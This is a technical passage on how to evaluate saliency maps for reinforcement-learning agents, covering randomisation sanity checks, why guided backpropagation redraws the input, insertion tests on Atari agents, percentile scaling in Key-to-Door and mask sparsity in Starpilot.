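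Adebayo and colleagues applied the test to Inception v3, a large network for photographs, and to small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a standard image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector often produces a convincing outline of the object in a photograph without using a network.

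An early version of the paper described guided backpropagation as completely unaffected by randomisation. In an erratum on the code's web page, Adebayo and colleagues later reported that the map stays the same when only the higher layers are randomised, but becomes distorted once the lowest layers are. Even with every layer randomised, it still closely resembles the input image.

Insensitivity to the higher layers is the more serious problem for an agent, because those layers turn the shapes that the lower convolutional layers detect into values and actions. A map that doesn't depend on the higher layers may show what the agent can detect, but it cannot explain why the agent moved left.

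### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

The failure follows from the guided rule, which discards negative derivatives at each rectifier. In a small example, a network with one hidden layer receives a two-pixel image (1, 0), where the first pixel is white and the second black. Four hidden units are active, two with input weights (1, 1) and two with (1, −1). The output is the sum of their activations, each multiplied by an output weight. The plain gradient is the sum of the four units' input weights, each multiplied by that unit's output weight. Guided backpropagation computes the same sum but leaves out units whose output weight is negative. The table compares two sets of output weights, one representing the trained network and the other the randomised network.

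| Output weights of the four units | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 2, −3 ("trained") | (0, 2) | (4, 0) |
| 3, −1, 3, −2 ("random") | (3, 1) | (6, 0) |

The plain gradient changes from a map of the second pixel to a map mainly of the first. The guided map is a multiple of (1, 0) in both rows, so after scaling it is identical to the image.

This happens because a unit is active only if its input weights resemble the image to some degree. If all the active units count positively, their shared resemblance to the image adds up and their differences cancel. In the plain gradient, units with negative output weights subtract some of that resemblance, so the result depends on the output weights. The differences cancel exactly in the guided maps above, because the two positive output weights are equal, and approximately in a wide layer with random weights. *Unifying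 Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proves for a network with one hidden layer that the guided map approaches the input image as the number of random filters grows. The paper extends the explanation to other methods that filter out negative terms during the backward pass, including a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

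*When Explanations Lie* (2019) had already found that several of these methods fail the randomisation test, and traced the failure to long products of matrices without negative entries. Such a product approaches a rank-1 matrix, which maps every starting signal to the same pattern and changes only its strength. The maps for "left" and "right" would then look alike, whichever action scored higher.

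Plain gradients avoid this because they keep the negative terms. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that every method it tested that leaves the gradient unmodified responds to randomisation. But even a plain gradient can outline objects in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a single random 3 by 3 filter, followed by a rectifier and a sum over the whole image. The derivative at each pixel depends only on which of the nine neighbouring units are active. That pattern is constant within a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map. A clear outline around a ball or a fish is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned anything about it.

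### Limits of the randomisation test

Passing the test is a low bar. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a map of pure noise passes easily. One factor in the SSIM score of two maps A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Plain gradients in rectifier networks are themselves noisy, so some of their success may come from the noise.

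Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should not change completely under the randomisation test, which randomises the top layers first. If the trained layers below do not respond to some part of the image, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should stay dark there even after the top layers are randomised. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient under randomisation but clearly better when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the classifier's output. They conclude that the randomisation test should not be used alone to rank methods.

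Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the result also depends on the task. In a classification photograph, the object that determines the label is usually the only prominent thing, so a trained and an untrained network may both yield a map of that object. Yona and Greenfeld placed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group. Both plain and guided maps highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network but both photographs for the untrained one, so on this task guided backpropagation did respond to what the network had learned.

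Game screens are more like these composite pictures than like ordinary photographs, because they contain several objects and only some of them matter at any moment. The failure that Adebayo and colleagues found may therefore be less severe for Atari agents, but that has to be tested on the agents themselves.

### Guided backpropagation for game agents

Rosynski and colleagues concluded that the edge-detector criticism does not seem to apply to reinforcement learning, but they list no experiment on a network with randomised weights, which is the test they dispute. The closest they came was a Seaquest agent saved after 325 episodes, when it still played more or less at random. Its plain and guided maps looked much alike, and both already had highlights around the objects. They interpreted this as the start of learning, but an untrained network might have produced similar highlights. A single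 map from an untrained network would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

Judging saliency maps by their completeness and stability also favours guided backpropagation, because a method that redraws the image will highlight most objects in most frames, whether or not the agent uses them.

One observation by Rosynski and colleagues counts against the edge-detector account. Some Seaquest agents had learned to stay at a certain depth and shoot left and right. Their guided maps were strong on fish at that depth and weak on fish elsewhere, whereas an edge detector would have marked all the fish. The plain gradient of the actor-critic agent's value showed the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the guided rule created it. They inferred that the agent would cope badly if fish began to arrive from other directions, but they did not change the game to test this. Later studies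 of other games did make such changes.

Guided maps of game agents probably reflect some of what the network has learned, as they did for the composite photographs, but nobody in this exchange has shown that they reflect the layers that choose the action. They are still useful for finding dead or wrongly connected layers, and some later work uses them to train robot agents. The plain gradient is noisier but is a safer starting point for explaining a particular choice, because it is at least a true derivative of the output in question.

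### A benchmark on four games

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, replaced judgement by eye with measurement. They compared five perturbation methods on Q-networks trained to play Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states from each game. Gradient maps were not among the five. The methods were:

- occlusion, which covers small squares with a single colour
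- the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues
- RISE, which covers the image with many random masks and averages the results
- LIME, which divides the image into segments and fits a simple linear model to the effect of removing them
- SARFA, which looks for changes that lower the probability of the chosen action while leaving the balance among the other actions alone

Most of the methods passed the randomisation test about as well as the best gradient methods had in earlier studies. The blur method was the main exception, because its maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer. They tried to fix this by covering each spot with black instead of blurring it, but that made hardly any difference. When they replaced the score with one that measured only the change in the chosen action's Q-value, the maps depended much more on the output layer.

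The formula for S_π suggests why. Let Δh be the change that the blur causes in the last hidden layer. Each output changes by the product of its weights with Δh, and the blur score squares these changes and adds them up over all the actions. If the output weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the expected sum is

nσ² ‖Δh‖²,

where n is the number of actions. Apart from a constant, this is just the size of the disturbance in the hidden layer. Adding up several actions averages out much of the randomness, so the map shows where blurring disturbs the network, whatever the output layer does with the disturbance. The change in a single Q-value depends much more on the particular weights of that action.

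By the same reasoning, a gradient map that sums squared derivatives over all the actions will tend to lose the information in the output layer. This is another reason to differentiate one chosen score, or the difference between two, and to state which.

### Insertion and deletion tests

Huber and colleagues' second measurement was an insertion test. They started with an image in which every pixel had been replaced, for instance with black. They then restored the real pixels in steps of 84, about 1.2% of the screen, beginning with those the saliency map ranked highest, and recorded the agent's output after each step. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones that matter, the output should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels from the real image first, so the output should fall early. Huber and colleagues left this test out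 because it is too similar to the way perturbation maps are made.

They recorded the chosen action's Q-value, as a measure of how good the state is, and the advantage as Wang and colleagues define it, which is that Q-value minus the average over all actions. The table gives the average areas for three of the methods and for random maps, with black as the replacement. Each cell lists the Q-value result first, then the advantage result.

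| Game | Occlusion (black) | SARFA (black) | Blur | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 / 1.23 | 0.83 / 1.70 | 0.66 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.06 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 / 0.59 | 1.53 / 1.22 | 0.58 / 0.20 | 0.51 / 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 / 0.28 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.73 / 0.26 | 0.56 / 0.13 |
| Breakout | 3.16 / 0.02 | 1.97 / 0.53 | 3.04 / 0.19 | 2.13 / 0.07 |

Among these methods, occlusion did best for the Q-value in every game, and SARFA did best for the advantage. Explaining why a state is good therefore requires a different map from explaining why the agent chose an action. In Pac-Man, the other methods frequently highlighted the score display, but SARFA did not in any of the maps that Huber and colleagues inspected. The score helps to predict future reward, but a player does not need it to choose a direction. The bright score display in the Enduro value map fits this pattern.

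The results depended heavily on the values used to fill the screen. When Huber and colleagues filled the Pac-Man screen with random values instead of black, the Q-value result for black occlusion fell from 3.08 to 0.54, below the 0.85 of a random map. But occlusion with grey squares scored 2.98 with random filling and 0.32 with black. An insertion score therefore partly reflects how similar the map's way of replacing pixels is to the test's.

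This matters for gradient maps, which are computed without replacing any pixels. In the earlier toy case, the second pixel of the observation (1, 0) is already black, so restoring it to a black image changes nothing, even though the output is sensitive to it. A gradient map that correctly marks such pixels scores worse on the insertion test. Poor insertion results would show that the map is a bad guide to how much each pixel contributes to the output, but not that it is wrong about sensitivity.

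Research on medical images has since confirmed that the results of deletion tests depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran deletion tests on a classifier of breast scans. When they replaced patches with black, most saliency methods scored about the same as a random ranking. When they instead excluded the selected patches from the network's computation, the methods' scores differed clearly from those of the random ranking. That solution relies on the attention layers of a transformer, which processes an image as separate patches. The convolutional networks in these Atari studies need a number at every pixel, so anyone who tests their maps this way still has to choose a replacement for the deleted pixels.

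## Key-to-Door: scaling a map by a percentile

Drawing a saliency map requires choosing which value to show at full brightness. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) gives a complete procedure for this step and applies it to an agent that had to pick up a key long before the key became useful.

### The task and the map

The agent sees a three-dimensional world in first person, as 64-by-64-pixel colour frames at 15 frames per second. Each episode of Key-to-Door has three phases. The agent first spends five seconds in two small connected rooms with a key at a random spot. Touching the key makes it disappear but brings no reward. The agent then has 30 seconds in another room to collect apples, which are worth about 180 points in total. Finally, it faces a locked door. If it touched the key earlier, the door opens and the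 agent can reach a goal worth 10 points.

This is hard to learn because the agent discounts future rewards, multiplying each one by 0.96 for every step of delay. The apple phase lasts 450 steps, and 0.96⁴⁵⁰ is about one hundred-millionth, so the 10 points have almost no weight while the agent is near the key.

Hung and colleagues' method, Temporal Value Transport, addresses this with a memory that stores a summary of every step. Predicting the coming reward at the door requires information about whether the agent took the key, so the network learns to look up memories from the first phase. When a look-up is strong enough, the algorithm adds part of the value predicted at the door to the rewards of the remembered steps. The agent then trains as if it had received a reward in the first phase. It learned to fetch the key, but the comparison agents did not do so reliably.

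The algorithm assigns the extra reward to moments in time rather than to objects, so Hung and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent had linked the reward to picking up the key. They recorded one episode, computed the gradient of V with respect to each frame, and published maps of two frames in which the key was visible. The key stood out, and they concluded that the value prediction in this phase was most sensitive to seeing it. In the journal version (Hung, Lillicrap et al., 2019), they call the result a "direct segmentation of the key".

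This interpretation is plausible because, with discounting, the value in the first phase would hardly depend on the key without the transported reward. But Adebayo and colleagues showed that gradients can outline objects even in an untrained network, so a visible key is not enough to establish the link. Hung and colleagues also trained an agent with the same memory network but without the transport, and maps of that agent would have made a good comparison.

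They did not test the map by removing the key from a frame to see whether V fell. They did train an agent with a blue key instead of a black one, and it learned just as easily, but that experiment tested only whether the memory look-up relied on the key resembling the black door.

The maps may also be incomplete. Each one covers only the current frame, although V depends on memories of earlier frames too. The value head also takes the policy's logits as input, and the program blocks gradients through that connection during training. If the block was still in place when the maps were computed, they omit any influence the frame has on V through the logits.

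### The recipe

Hung and colleagues started with three derivatives at each pixel, one per colour, and combined them into

g = √(r² + g′² + b²),

where r, g′ and b are the derivatives of V with respect to the red, green and blue values. Derivatives of 3, −4 and 0 give 5. Squaring removes the signs, just as taking absolute values does.

They then smoothed each map using a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. Next they found g₉₇, the 97th percentile of the smoothed values over all pixels and time steps of the episode.

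Finally, they laid each frame over a black background and gave each pixel the opacity

α = min(0.3 + 0.7 ĝ/g₉₇, 1),

where ĝ is the pixel's smoothed value. A pixel with no saliency appears at 30% of its normal brightness. A pixel at or above g₉₇ appears at full brightness.

### Percentile or maximum

The obvious alternative, dividing by the largest value in the map, often fails. The table shows why, using ten invented pixel values, one of which is extreme. Ten values are too few for a 97th percentile, so the example uses the 90th, taken here as the ninth value from the bottom.

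| Pixel value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by the maximum, 200 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.035 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Divided by the 90th percentile, 10, and capped at 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Scaling by the maximum leaves nine of the ten pixels nearly black. Scaling by the percentile makes the differences among those nine visible, but the pixels with values 10 and 200 now look the same, even though one derivative is twenty times the other.

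Real gradient maps contain such extremes. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that a few pixels have much higher gradients than the average, and that maps may come out almost entirely black unless these values are capped. They considered a cap at the 99th percentile sufficient. Later work on the game Starpilot uses the same percentile and then applies a hard threshold.

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, measured how much a viewer misses in attribution maps for image classifiers, mainly using integrated gradients. When they scaled a map of a fireboat photograph by its maximum, only about the top 500 pixels were visible, and these held 7.7% of the total attribution. The maximum was about 25 times the value of the faintest pixel a viewer would need to see to take in 75% of the total, so that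 pixel was indistinguishable from black. Capping the map at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio to 5, enough to make the pixel visible.

A lower cap is not always better. Sundararajan and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists to compare two displays of the same attributions on 87 retinal images. One display scaled values by the maximum, while the other capped them at the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th to zero. The doctors preferred the uncapped display about two to one. It missed important features more often, but the capped display more often highlighted features they considered irrelevant. A network may rely on features that doctors consider irrelevant, so the study measures how useful the displays were to doctors, not how faithful they were to the network.

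"Removing the top few per cent" can also mean different things. By default, Captum, Meta's open-source library for explaining neural networks, caps the highest values that together make up 2% of the map's total, however many pixels that is. In the ten-pixel example, the total is 246 and the extreme pixel holds 81% of it, so Captum's rule would keep 200 as the scale and give the same result as scaling by the maximum. Readers therefore can't reconstruct the picture if a paper reports only "2% of outliers removed".

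### One scale for the episode or one for each frame

Hung and colleagues computed a single percentile for the whole episode. Computing a new one for every frame would support different conclusions.

Suppose two frames have the same pattern of saliency, but every value in the second is a hundred times smaller. Four pixels in the first frame have the values 100, 50, 10 and 0, and the same pixels in the second have 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the episode's scale be 100 and each frame's own scale be its highest value. Hung and colleagues' formula then gives these opacities:

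| Pixel | Episode scale, strong frame | Episode scale, faint frame | Own scale, strong frame | Own scale, faint frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With one scale for the episode, the second frame is almost uniformly dim, which correctly shows that V was much less sensitive to it. Scaling each frame by its own percentile makes the two maps identical, whichever percentile is used. If every value in a frame shrinks by a factor of 100, so does the frame's percentile, and the factor cancels in the division.

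Episode scaling therefore lets a viewer compare the strength of saliency at different times, at least below the cap. Per-frame scaling reveals the pattern in a faint frame, which episode scaling hides, but it only lets a viewer compare pixels within the same frame. A flash of brightness in a video scaled this way is no evidence that the agent became more sensitive to anything at that moment.

Scaling each frame by its own 97th percentile would also always bring about 3% of its pixels, or 123 of the 4,096 in a Key-to-Door frame, to full brightness, even if V hardly depended on the frame. The episode scale doesn't guarantee bright pixels in every frame, so a fully bright key would be a stronger result. Its saliency would have to be in the top 3% for the entire episode, including the apple phase, which lasts six times as long as the key phase and so has much more influence on g₉₇. Hung and colleagues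 do not report whether the key's pixels reached the cap.

Rosynski and colleagues tried both kinds of scaling on guided backpropagation maps of their Atari agents. Separate scales made the highlights flash more strongly, while a single scale for the whole video gave smoother transitions and best showed the differences between the value and advantage streams. They also suggested that whole-video scaling lets viewers recognise states the agent has rarely visited, because the gradients there are weaker. But a faint frame alone does not identify an unfamiliar state, since gradients can also be weak when a rectifier is inactive or, in a policy map, when the agent is confident.

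The same problem occurs with still images. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) explained a classifier that detects damaged grain. They note that when each map has its own scale, the strongest pixel always gets the same colour, so maps of very different strength look equally important. They instead scale by the 99th percentile over a whole set of maps. Captum scales each image separately, but warns that the picture may be misleading if the scale is close to zero.

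An episode scale still hides differences in overall gradient size between episodes. If the agent plays again and its gradients are twice as large throughout, g₉₇ doubles too and the maps look the same. Comparing episodes, or two agents, requires a scale fixed in advance. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) uses such a scale for maps that show where a classifier detects a concept such as stripes. It takes the upper limit from example images that contain the concept and the lower limit from images that don't.

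Even with a shared scale, we can compare only the size of derivatives. If one agent's rewards are ten times larger than another's, its values and their gradients may be ten times larger too, even though both agents depend on the image in the same way.

### What smoothing and opacity do to the picture

Smoothing can change which parts of a map look important. A Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 2 pixels leaves about 4% of an isolated pixel's value at its centre and spreads the rest around it. A lone derivative of 200 becomes a blurred spot with a peak of 8, about five pixels wide at half its height. A broad patch of pixels with value 10 stays at 10, so it is now brighter than the spot. Hung and colleagues smoothed the map before computing the percentile, so smoothing had already weakened isolated extremes, and the cap mainly affected high values that covered several neighbouring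 pixels.

Smoothing spreads a single pixel into a spot five pixels wide, which a viewer may mistake for a small object. It also blurs the edges of real objects. The map cannot separate the key from the wall immediately behind it, so "segmentation" is too strong a word. Any sharp outline in the published picture comes from the frame, which is visible through the map.

This smoothing differs from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Smilkov and colleagues found that a pixel's derivative can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Averaging signed derivatives over many such images lets random positive and negative values cancel. Hung and colleagues used the derivatives at only one image and removed their signs before smoothing, so random fluctuations leave an even haze instead of canceling.

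In a second comparison by Sundararajan and colleagues, on 51 retinal images, doctors preferred simple outlines of the highlighted regions to the capped map by about two to one, although the outlines missed important features more often. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that adjusting a display until it matches what an expert expects encourages confirmation bias.

The minimum opacity of 0.3 keeps the surroundings visible, so a viewer can tell where in the room the highlighted pixels are. Captum offers a similar display without a minimum, in which pixels with no attribution disappear. The minimum also makes differences in saliency look smaller. A pixel with a scaled value of 0.2 has an opacity of 0.44, and one with a scaled value of 0.4 has an opacity of 0.58, so twice the saliency produces only about 1.3 times the opacity.

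The frame's brightness also affects how salient a pixel looks, because each pixel is displayed at its own brightness multiplied by its opacity. A white wall pixel with no saliency appears at 0.3, while a pixel with a brightness of 0.2 appears at 0.2 even if its saliency is the highest in the episode, so the wall looks more important. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same side effect in methods that multiply the gradient by the image, where a black object can never be highlighted. The standard key in Key-to-Door was black, so its darkest parts would look much the same at any opacity, and some of the contrast that makes it stand out may come from the brighter pixels around it. Printing the map separately, beside the original frame, would avoid the problem.

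## Starpilot: binary masks and mask sparsity

Starpilot is a Procgen game in which the player steers an aircraft among small, fast-moving enemies and projectiles. Trumpp and colleagues used it to investigate why some agents play better when they receive sharper images. They scaled their gradient maps by a high percentile, as Hung and colleagues did in Key-to-Door, then divided each map into kept and discarded pixels and reported the fraction discarded. Researchers can use this fraction to compare many agents without inspecting each map, but several factors besides the agent's strategy can change it.

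### Sharper images and better scores

Procgen images are normally 64 × 64 pixels. Trumpp and colleagues wrote Procgen-HD, a version of the benchmark that draws the same scenes at other sizes, and trained agents on images 48, 64, 80, 96 and 112 pixels a side. Larger images show the same part of the game world in finer detail. In the smaller images, it is hard to tell which way the player's aircraft is pointing.

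The comparison used two encoders, Impala and Impoola, with identical convolutional layers. These layers shrink the image eightfold in each direction, so a 64-pixel frame becomes an 8 by 8 grid and a 112-pixel frame becomes a 14 by 14 grid. Each cell holds the responses of several dozen filters. Impala, the usual encoder for Procgen, flattens the grid into one long list and learns separate weights for every position. Impoola first averages each filter's responses over the whole grid, which leaves one number per filter.

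With 96-pixel images and three times the standard number of filters, Impala's list has 13,824 entries and Impoola's has 96. Impala then has 4.4 million parameters, 80% of them in the layer that takes the list as input. Impoola has 0.9 million in total at every image resolution.

In the main experiments, the agents trained on 200 levels of each of the 16 games and then played levels drawn from the full range. As resolution increased, Impoola's test scores rose substantially, while Impala's rose only slightly with three times the standard number of filters and fell with twice the standard number. With each design at its best setting, Impoola scored 28% higher than Impala. With four times the standard number of filters, the gap between Impoola's training and test scores shrank from about 0.3 at 48 pixels to 0.23 at 112, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal.

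The gains were largest in games with small or distant objects, including Starpilot. In a harder version of Starpilot, Impoola's score kept improving as the input images grew to 224 pixels a side. The performance result has broad support, with five training runs for each game and setting, but the saliency analysis meant to explain it covers only Starpilot, at twice the standard number of filters.

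### From map to mask

Trumpp and colleagues processed each frame as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of V(x), for the value map, or of log π(a|x), for the policy map, with respect to the image.
2. Take the absolute value.
3. Divide the map by its own 99th percentile and cap the result at 1.
4. Keep the pixels whose scaled value is above 0.1 and discard the rest.
5. Record the fraction of pixels below the threshold, which is the mask sparsity.

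They averaged the sparsity over all the frames of five complete episodes, separately for training and test levels.

If Mᵢ is the absolute gradient at pixel i and q₉₉ is the 99th percentile of the frame's map, the sparsity is

s = share of pixels with Mᵢ < 0.1 q₉₉.

A sparsity of 0.8 means that one pixel in five passes the threshold. The cap in step 3 does not affect s, because every capped pixel is far above the threshold.

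The paper's figure shows the discarded pixels in grey and labels the others as the regions "retained" by the policy and value heads. However, the network processed the whole image, because the program drew the masks after training and never applied them to the input. The sparsity of these masks therefore describes the gradient map rather than the network's computation. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) instead builds masks into Procgen agents, which learn to ignore unnecessary relations between parts of what they observe, so sparsity is part of how those agents compute.

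### Findings and interpretation

Impoola's policy sparsity rose steadily from about 0.72 at 64 pixels to 0.82 at 112, while Impala's stayed largely constant on test levels. Value sparsity stayed roughly flat for both encoders, and the value masks covered large parts of the scene.

The two Impoola figures come from images of different sizes, so it helps to convert them into pixels.

| Impoola policy mask | 64 by 64 | 112 by 112 |
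|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the image | 4,096 | 12,544 |
| Mask sparsity | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Pixels kept | about 1,150 | about 2,260 |
| Share of the scene kept | 28% | 18% |

The gradient exceeds the threshold at nearly twice as many pixels, but the part of the scene they cover shrinks by about a third. It would therefore be wrong to describe the mask as showing that the policy depends on fewer pixels.

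Trumpp and colleagues interpreted the rise as more focused attention. They argued that blurring hides small objects at low resolution, while sharper images make them distinct, so Impoola can concentrate on the aircraft, nearby enemies and projectiles and suppress the background. In their view, Impala shows no such change because its architecture cannot process the extra detail effectively. The published masks fit this account, since Impoola's cluster tightly around objects while Impala's are diffuse even at high resolution.

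They reasoned that the gradient of V(x) naturally spreads over the whole image because V(x) assesses the situation as a whole. This is possible, but value gradients are not always diffuse. In Key-to-Door, for example, Hung and colleagues found that the gradient of V picked out a single key. The choice of outputs may also explain part of the contrast between the value and policy maps. Anything that affects every action equally disappears from a map of log π(a|x), as in the driving example, but it can remain in the value map.

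These explanations were proposed after the measurements. Trumpp and colleagues did not change the image, for example by hiding the background or moving an enemy, to test whether the sparser maps went with a policy that relied on less of the scene.

### The shape of the gradient distribution

Each frame has its own scale, so doubling all its gradients leaves the mask sparsity unchanged. This is useful when comparing resolutions, because spreading a scene over three times as many pixels tends to reduce each pixel's influence. However, a frame in which the policy hardly responds to the image counts as much in the average as one in which it responds strongly.

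The remaining factor is the shape of the distribution, meaning how the gradient sizes of ordinary pixels compare with the largest ones. We can calculate s for some standard distributions and compare the reported values with the results.

Suppose first that the gradient at each pixel is Gaussian noise with mean zero. The absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 2.576 in 1% of cases, so the threshold is a tenth of that, 0.2576. About 20% of absolute values are smaller than this, so s is 0.20.

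If the gradient sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the share above t is e^(−t). The 99th percentile is then ln 100 = 4.605, the threshold is 0.4605, and

s = 1 − e^(−0.4605) = 0.37.

In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the gradient size is Gaussian, with some standard deviation σ. A larger σ means a longer tail of extreme values. The 99th percentile lies 2.326σ above the mean of the logarithms, and taking a tenth of it subtracts ln 10 = 2.303. Dividing by σ gives

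s = Φ(2.326 − 2.303/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The result is 0.51 for σ = 1 and 0.79 for σ = 1.5. If Impoola's policy gradients were log-normal, the rise from 0.72 to 0.82 would correspond to an increase in σ from about 1.3 to 1.6.

Impoola's maps are therefore far from uniform Gaussian noise. But noise whose strength varies across the image can also produce a high sparsity. Suppose the gradient is random everywhere, but ten times stronger in a busy quarter of the screen than in the rest. The 99th percentile then comes from the busy quarter, most values in the rest fall below a tenth of it, and s is 0.76. This is higher than Impoola's value at 64 pixels, although the example assumes nothing about training or strategy.

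Noise is a realistic concern because ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's input gradients regular, and they tend towards white noise as networks get deeper (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*). The encoders in Starpilot have 15 convolutional layers.

The value of s also depends on how the program combines each pixel's three colour derivatives into one value, which Trumpp and colleagues do not state in the paper. For Gaussian noise that is independent in the three colours, s is 0.20 if each colour value counts separately or if the program averages the signed derivatives. It falls to about 0.01 if the program takes the largest absolute derivative, as Simonyan and colleagues did, or the root of the sum of squares, as Hung and colleagues did. Under either of those two rules, the program discards a pixel only when all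 three derivatives are small, which rarely happens by chance. In a trained network the three derivatives probably vary together to some extent, so the choice of rule should matter less. Applying one rule to all the agents keeps the comparison between them fair, but 0.72 is not comparable with a value from a study that used a different rule.

### Small objects and scattered pixels

Because the threshold depends on the 99th percentile, a small object with a high gradient can fail to raise it, which matters in a game full of small objects. Suppose the background has a gradient of 1 everywhere and one object has a gradient of 100. If the object covers 2% of the frame, the 99th percentile is 100 and the threshold is 10, so the whole background falls below the threshold and s is 0.98. If the object covers only 0.5% of the frame, the 99th percentile lies in the background and equals 1. The threshold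 is then 0.1, so every pixel passes and s is 0.

The map with the more concentrated gradient therefore receives the lowest possible sparsity. One per cent of a 64×64-pixel frame is about 41 pixels, or a square a little over 6 pixels wide. If a policy depended mainly on one projectile smaller than that, its mask could look diffuse. Real backgrounds are uneven, so the switch would be less abrupt than in this example, but the error would be in the same direction.

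Sparsity also doesn't depend on where the kept pixels are, so shuffling the pixels of a map leaves it unchanged. The 1,150 pixels that survive at 64 by 64 could form one square block about 34 pixels wide or be scattered evenly across the sky. Trumpp and colleagues write that higher sparsity indicates a "smaller, more localized region", but it only shows that the region is smaller. The evidence that Impoola's kept pixels lie together, and on the right objects, comes from the few masks printed in the paper.

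### How resolution and averaging could change the masks

Impoola's averaging layer affects the gradient directly, whatever the agent has learned. Let m_pc be the response of filter c at position p of the final grid, and let e_c be its average over the n positions. The output f depends on the grid only through these averages, so

∂f/∂m_pc = (1/n) ∂f/∂e_c.

The right-hand side is the same for every position, so the backward pass enters Impoola's convolutional layers with identical values across the whole scene. Any differences between positions arise below that point, from which units the local image has activated and from the image border. Empty patches of sky that look alike and have similar surroundings therefore receive similar gradients.

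In Impala, every position has its own learned weights, so two identical patches of sky in different parts of the image can have very different gradients. This could make Impala's masks patchy and diffuse, while Impoola's could follow the visible content more closely. The two designs' masks might already differ in this way before training.

Higher resolution could raise sparsity because of geometry alone. Adebayo and colleagues showed that the gradient of even an untrained convolutional filter can trace edges. When an image grows from 64 to 112 pixels a side, the length of an object's outline grows in proportion to the side, but the number of pixels in the image grows with the square of the side. If Impoola's mask consisted only of outlines a fixed number of pixels thick, the share of the scene it kept would be multiplied by 64/112, falling from 28% to 16%. Sparsity would rise from 0.72 to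 0.84, a slightly larger increase than Trumpp and colleagues measured.

This calculation shows that sparsity could rise by this much without the policy starting to depend on different objects. It does not establish that the masks are outlines. Impala has the same convolutional layers and its sparsity did not rise, so the outline explanation works only if Impala's position-specific weights hide the effect.

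Another possible cause is the receptive field, the area of the input image that can influence a single cell of the final grid. It is 141 pixels wide in both encoders. A cell in the corner of the grid can therefore respond to the whole of a 64-pixel image, but it reaches only about 70 pixels across a 112-pixel one. Each cell's gradient covers a smaller share of the scene as resolution increases, which could make the overall map sparser.

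Trumpp and colleagues tested variants of the Impala network that could help to separate these effects. In one, stronger downsampling in the first block widened the receptive field to 204 pixels, or 213% of a 96-pixel image, which is close to the standard network's coverage at 64 pixels. Another had larger filters, and a third had an additional block of layers. The researchers compared the variants' scores but did not report their mask sparsity.

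Each agent was also tested on frames from its own episodes. An agent that survives longer in Starpilot may reach scenes with more enemies. Long episodes also carry more weight, because the average covers every frame. Part of the difference between two agents could therefore come from what was on the screen. Procgen-HD can draw the same scene at every resolution, so a fairer comparison would test all the networks on one fixed set of recorded scenes.

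Other evidence in the same study suggests an explanation other than focused attention. When Trumpp and colleagues reduced the output of Impala's final encoder layer from 256 numbers to 50, its training scores fell but its test scores improved at both resolutions they tried. They inferred that this bottleneck discourages overfitting, and assumed that the same effect explains part of Impoola's advantage. This result is stronger evidence than the masks about the cause of the performance gain, because the researchers changed the network and measured the effect.

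*Impoola* (2025), the paper that introduced the averaging design, also suggests that Impoola generalises better because the network reacts less to shifts in an object's position. Its evidence is that the gains were largest in games where the view does not stay centred on the player. Starpilot is one of those games. These explanations are compatible, since a network could both react less to position and have more concentrated gradients.

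### Where to put the threshold

Trumpp and colleagues used a single threshold, 0.1, and gave no reason for the choice. The table shows how much the sparsity of the reference distributions depends on the threshold. The last column gives the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is computed without one.

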